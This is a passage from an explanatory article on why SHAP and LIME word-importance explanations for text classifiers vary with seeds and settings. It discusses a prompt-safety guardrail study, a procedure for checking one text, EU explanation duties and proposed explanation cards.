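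*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) takes a Bayesian approach, which treats the scores as uncertain. Its versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP give a range for each feature, such as one that has a 95% probability of containing the feature's importance. They can also estimate how many altered copies of the input a user needs.

In "not bad film", ten random orderings typically give the score for "not" a 95% interval of about ±0.25. To decide whether "not" really ranks above "bad", a reader needs an interval for the difference between their scores. The two scores always add up to 0.3 in this example, so any error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The interval for the difference is therefore about ±0.50, twice as wide.

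The exact difference is 0.3, so ten orderings usually aren't enough to show which word ranks higher. With 100 orderings the interval shrinks to ±0.16, which is usually narrow enough. A plot that shows only a separate interval for each word could mislead readers. If they combined the intervals as if the errors were independent, they would get ±0.35 for the difference with ten orderings.

An interval accounts only for the sources of randomness included in its calculation. If Kernel SHAP uses 100 fixed background rows, an interval based on the sampled coalitions doesn't show how much the SHAP values would change with another 100 rows. Merrick and Taly's intervals do account for the choice of rows, but only for rows drawn from the same population.

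### Settings that none of these methods choose

All these methods take the value function as given. Musco and Witter say that they estimate Shapley values once the value function is fixed. Baniecki and colleagues treat the full dataset as the correct background, so their method can't show whether a refused applicant should be compared with all borrowers or only with accepted ones. Yang and colleagues trained their explainer on scores calculated with padding tokens, so anyone who prefers mask tokens would have to recalculate those scores.

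With 10,000 orderings, the score of "not" in "not bad film" is about +0.30 ± 0.01 for the original outputs and −0.15 ± 0.01 when glowing reviews fill the gaps, so the word is still red in one explanation and blue in the other. A better estimate also doesn't show which of two trees of word groups to use, or whether to explain probabilities or log-odds.

More precise estimates make it easier to recognise differences that don't come from random sampling. If two explanations of the same text have narrow intervals that don't overlap, random sampling is an unlikely reason for the disagreement. The users should then compare their replacements, backgrounds, word groups and output scales before running the model more times.

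## What one highlighted text can be used for

People use highlighted words to look for faults in a classifier, to review moderation decisions, to justify a decision to the person it affects, and as input for other software. Unstable highlighting does less damage when a developer is looking for faults, because they can test a suspicious word in seconds and drop it if it was a false lead. A refused applicant usually can't test anything, and a program that acts on the scores treats one that arose by chance the same as a reliable one.

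### Cheap leads for a developer

In the "cheap cardboard sets" review, the classifier labelled a complaint as praise, and SHAP gave the word "good" more than half of the credit. A developer can replace "good" with "decent" and run the classifier again. If the output hardly changes, SHAP pointed to the wrong word, and the developer has used only one model run to find out. A single explanation is useful here if it is better than guessing. SHAP met that standard in Schoenegger and colleagues' test of machine-text detectors, where its top word came from the expected kind of sentence more often than a top word chosen by random scores.

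Hiding one word at a time can sometimes identify words to investigate with fewer model runs than SHAP. For a 100-word review, this test takes 100 runs, half as many as Kernel SHAP with 200 samples, and involves no random sampling. In "not bad film", it shows the effect of "bad", which SHAP doesn't highlight. But the test misses words that can substitute for each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either is enough for a positive verdict, hiding one changes nothing, whereas SHAP would give credit to both.

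An explanation that leaves out an important word can do more harm than one that highlights an irrelevant word. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts said whether they trusted a model after seeing one of several explanations. Their answers depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. Most experts trusted the model if the explanation left these out, although they found the same model untrustworthy when they saw how it worked. Those explanations were deliberately misleading, but an unlucky seed could also keep a worrying word out of a top-five list, so a developer can't conclude from one harmless list that the classifier ignores such words.

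### When a threshold turns scores into labels

Companies that run chatbots often use a guardrail, a separate model that checks each prompt for unsafe requests. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, point out that safety reviewers and auditors may need to know why a guardrail blocked a prompt. They trained a guardrail called LEG to label the unsafe words itself, and compared it with labels from SHAP. To get the SHAP labels, they took these steps:

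1. Use SHAP to explain a classifier's probability that the prompt is unsafe.
2. Add up the scores of the tokens in each word.
3. Label a word "unsafe" if its total is above a threshold, chosen in advance to give the best labels on separate development data.

The last step can change a word's label because of a difference in score that would barely show on a heatmap. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the word "hacking" consists of two tokens. In one run they score 0.07 and 0.04, for a total of 0.11, so the word counts as unsafe. In another run they score 0.06 and 0.03, for a total of 0.09, so the word counts as safe.

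Two runs of SHAP are more likely to disagree about whether to highlight a word when its exact score is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the random error in a word's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two runs would then disagree 43% of the time about a word with an exact score of 0.11, but only 4% of the time about a word with an exact score of 0.14.

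Islam and Surdeanu don't report rerunning SHAP on the same prompt, so we don't know how many of their labels would have changed. They say SHAP hid the tokens in a structured way rather than at random, so reruns may even have agreed perfectly. The labels could still depend on the settings. For example, if Partition SHAP stops early and divides 0.24 equally among six tokens, each token gets 0.04. A one-token word then stays below the threshold, but a three-token word gets 0.12 and is labeled "unsafe" only because the tokenizer split it into more pieces.

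The table shows how well the labels matched the reference labels when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The measure is the F1 score, which is 100 if a method finds all the unsafe words and labels no others.

| Dataset | SHAP, smaller classifier | SHAP, larger classifier | LEG, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 79.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 33.4 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
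| ToxicChat0124 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 66.0 |

SHAP did much worse, but this doesn't prove that it misdescribed the classifier. The reference labels were the words that GPT-4o-mini marked as unsafe, whereas SHAP measures which words changed the classifier's output. LEG also learned from labels of this kind, while the SHAP method could only adjust its threshold. Even a human expert agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o-mini often marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

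A reviewer who sees the whole prompt can correct some of these mistakes. One example in the same paper is "How to kill a computer process?", where a reviewer can easily dismiss a red "kill". Software that suspends a user's account after ten unsafe words in their prompts would need much steadier scores.

Reviewers may also be sceptical of word heatmaps in general. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), people who reviewed news stories with a word heatmap estimated the AI assistant's accuracy at 46% on average, compared with 59% for people who saw a different kind of explanation. Neither kind made people agree with the assistant significantly more often. The study didn't test what happens when the highlighting changes between runs.

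### Stable lists and stable scores

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found large changes in scores but almost none in the list of top features. The study used a table of US census data and a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. With three equally wide bands, everyone under 41.3 was assigned an age of 29.2.

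Across 120 people, the SHAP score for age typically changed by 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability, which was 59 times as much as it changed between two seeds. For the typical person, though, the top three features stayed the same, and the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. Age often moved at least one place in the ranking, but usually without changing the top three.

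Patel didn't change any SHAP settings in this comparison. SHAP gets the same altered rows whether the ages are rounded before or after it mixes the person's values with the background. The experiment is therefore equivalent to explaining the original model with the person's age and the background ages rounded, which changes both the input and the target.

Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Give Me Some Credit, where the top feature often changed although the scores moved very little. The gaps between the scores explain how both can happen. If feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$, the two change places only if

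$$\Delta_j-\Delta_i>\phi_i-\phi_j$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in a feature's score. Suppose the four highest scores are 0.20, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02. The third can rise by 0.03, almost half its size, without changing the order. If the scores are 0.021, 0.020, 0.019 and 0.018, a rise of only 0.0025 takes the fourth feature to second place and pushes another out of the top three.

The right check therefore depends on how the highlighted text is used. Someone who reads only the top three words needs clear gaps between the scores, especially between third and fourth place. Someone who compares the sizes of the scores or applies a threshold needs the scores to be stable. Patel notes that people who justify a decision often rely on the sizes, for instance to say whether age mattered a lot or a little. The exact numbers come from one dataset, one feature and one model, so they may not carry over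 to other cases.

### Checking one text

Someone with a single disputed text can find out which of the highlighted words depend on the settings:

1. Record every setting, including the versions of the model and the SHAP library, the explanation method, the replacement, any background sample, the word groups, the output scale, the budget, the batch size and the seed.
2. Run the explanation with at least three seeds. Partition SHAP normally gives the same result each time, so its users can go straight to the next step.
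3. Double the budget until every seed gives the same top words and another doubling doesn't change them.
4. Change the replacement. Then change it back and try different word groups.
5. Report the words that stayed at the top throughout. For each of the others, name the setting that removed it.

For a text of 16 tokens or fewer, running all the coalitions is simpler and makes the second and third steps unnecessary. There are at most 65,536 coalitions, which would take about a minute at a thousand runs a second.

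The order of the steps matters, because sampling noise can look like the effect of a setting. Patel recommends comparing any apparent effect with the change that a new seed alone causes. In the census experiment, LIME's scores for age also changed with the age bands, but in four of the six versions the change was no larger than the difference between two ordinary LIME runs.

The next table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for a 64-token film review that a classifier labels positive. The first four rows are for Kernel SHAP, and the last is for Partition SHAP.

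| Replacement | Word groups | Samples | Top three words | Score of "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | None | 2,000 | Seed 1: superb, but, relief. Seed 2: superb, acting, dull. Seed 3: but, superb, acting | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Mask token | None | 4,000 | superb, but, dull (all seeds) | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Mask token | None | 8,000 | superb, but, dull (all seeds) | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Ellipsis | None | 8,000 | superb, dull, acting (all seeds) | 0.14 to 0.15 |
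| Mask token | Default tree | Whole tree | superb, but, acting | 0.22 |

"Relief" appeared once and disappeared with more samples, so its appearance was probably due to sampling noise. "But" dropped out when an ellipsis replaced the mask token, and "dull" dropped out when SHAP grouped the words. Only "superb" stayed in the top three throughout, and the user can report that. Its score halved with the ellipsis, so any report of how much it contributed should say which replacement was used.

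These tests would take about 69,000 model runs, or 18 minutes at the speed Yang and colleagues measured for restaurant reviews. That is too slow to do for every blocked prompt but reasonable when someone appeals a block.

### What a surviving word shows

"Superb" stayed in the top three throughout the tests, so its place there doesn't depend on which of the tested seeds, replacements or word groups the user chose. This doesn't show that the classifier relies on the word, because stable scores can still be wrong, as Patel also stresses. A word that drops out of the list can still matter to the classifier.

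The way to test a word is to change it. Islam and Surdeanu did this with LEG's own labels by masking the words that LEG most confidently labelled unsafe. They then measured how well LEG could still tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. These are the F1 scores for the medium-sized version, with training and test data from the same dataset:

| Dataset | Full prompt | Top word masked | Top two masked | Top three masked |
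|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 52.0 | 40.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.1 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 77.0 |
| ToxicChat0124 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 37.1 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG relies on the words it highlights. The large fall on AEGIS2.0 supports this, but the evidence from WildGuardMix is weaker. The masks themselves may cause part of the fall, so masking the same number of random words as a comparison would make the test more convincing.

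The user with the film review could replace "superb" with "good", "adequate" and "poor", and make similar changes to a few lower-ranked words. If replacing "superb" lowers the output much more than the other changes do, the classifier's prediction for this review depends on that word. The user would need to test other reviews to find out whether "superb" matters in them too.

### Reasons for the person affected

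The person who receives a decision usually can't run any of these checks, but European law gives some idea of what an explanation should let them do. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) describes two aims of public authorities' duty to explain decisions. The recipient should be able to understand the decision and act on it, and the body that hears a challenge should be able to check whether the decision was lawful. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't explicitly state a right to an explanation, but it similarly requires that people receive meaningful information that gives them grounds to challenge an automated decision.

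An explanation that changes with the random seed serves these aims badly. The refused loan applicant's sensible next step depended on which run's explanation the lender happened to send. The applicant also can't effectively dispute a reason that the lender could replace by running the software again.

Even stable scores may not be enough to justify a decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports broad agreement that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable. The paper cites the view that a justification should reveal the norms behind a decision and let people challenge them. A SHAP score can show that low savings raised the predicted risk, but not why low savings are an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

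The same paper said in 2022 that nobody had settled how far EU law requires explanations, and that the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide this for the GDPR. The court has since ruled on this in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, cite the case as showing that people are owed some form of explanation for fully automated decisions.

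The papers also describe two articles of the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give professional users the information they need to interpret the output. This requirement applies from December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, and from August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. When a high-risk system plays a role in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. None of the duties these papers describe mentions SHAP or sets a number of runs, so it is unclear whether a single run would ever be enough to meet them.

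Bibal and colleagues note that online marketplaces must tell consumers the main parameters behind a ranking and their relative importance, so a list of parameters alone is not enough. A company that used SHAP for this would need stable scores as well as a stable order.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers supply a card with each explanation, stating in plain language what the reader can and can't conclude from it. This moves the responsibility for avoiding misreadings from the reader to the provider, who has access to the model and can run the necessary tests.

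One of their examples is a card for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease from a table of patient data. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP score for age is −0.22. In a plot of other patients, the scores for age rise as patients get older, so the doctor might think the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the scores rise in this way but the predicted risk falls. This can happen because a change in age also changes the scores of the other features, which the plot for age leaves out.

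To make the card, the provider finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their scores for age. The provider then gives the model different ages for these patients and adds two lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in predicted risk. If the lines are far apart, the plot isn't a reliable guide to how age affects the prediction.

A card for text would have to look different. Günther and colleagues check whether similar patients get similar scores, but not whether the scores for one patient change with the seed or the replacement. Some of their mathematics also becomes weaker for long inputs. They prove that if each feature's score depends only slightly on the other features, a simple sum of separate effects comes close to the model's output in that region. The mean squared error is at most

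$$d^2\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ limits how much each score varies because of the others. With 10 features, the limit is $100\varepsilon$. With a 100-word text, it is $10{,}000\varepsilon$, which guarantees little unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

A text card could instead report the results of the checks above. For the invented film review, it might read: "'Superb' was among the top three words in every test. The other two changed with the settings. The depth of the colour depends on what replaces a hidden word." The card should also give the result of replacing "superb", since that is the only direct evidence that the word affects the model's output.

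In a related proposal, Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the results of several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. They would also compare the differences between runs with the differences between randomly generated rankings, to help readers judge whether the runs differ much. This would deal with random variation, but a card would still have to name the replacement and the comparison group.

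### Whether showing the variation changes trust

No published study seems to have shown people several SHAP runs for one text and measured how their trust changed. Günther and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work. Patel and Hwang and colleagues also call for research on how this variation affects readers or how to explain it to them.

*Show or Suppress?* (2021) comes closest to testing how readers react when they learn that the same input and the same model can produce two explanations. It compared explanations that show the uncertainty in feature scores with explanations that suppress it, and measured trust, perceived helpfulness and the quality of people's decisions. However, that uncertainty came from the model's inputs, such as an imprecise measurement, and readers might react differently when the input is the same and only the explanation changes.

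*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested another kind of explanation, which describes how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Some participants saw a single value for each change and others saw a range. Only those who saw ranges relied on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features. The result doesn't prove that ranges work better than single values, because chance can make one group's effect significant and the other's not. The ranges also showed which values would change the answer, not how uncertain the explanation was, so a provider who wants to show how much SHAP scores vary would have to test the display on its own readers.
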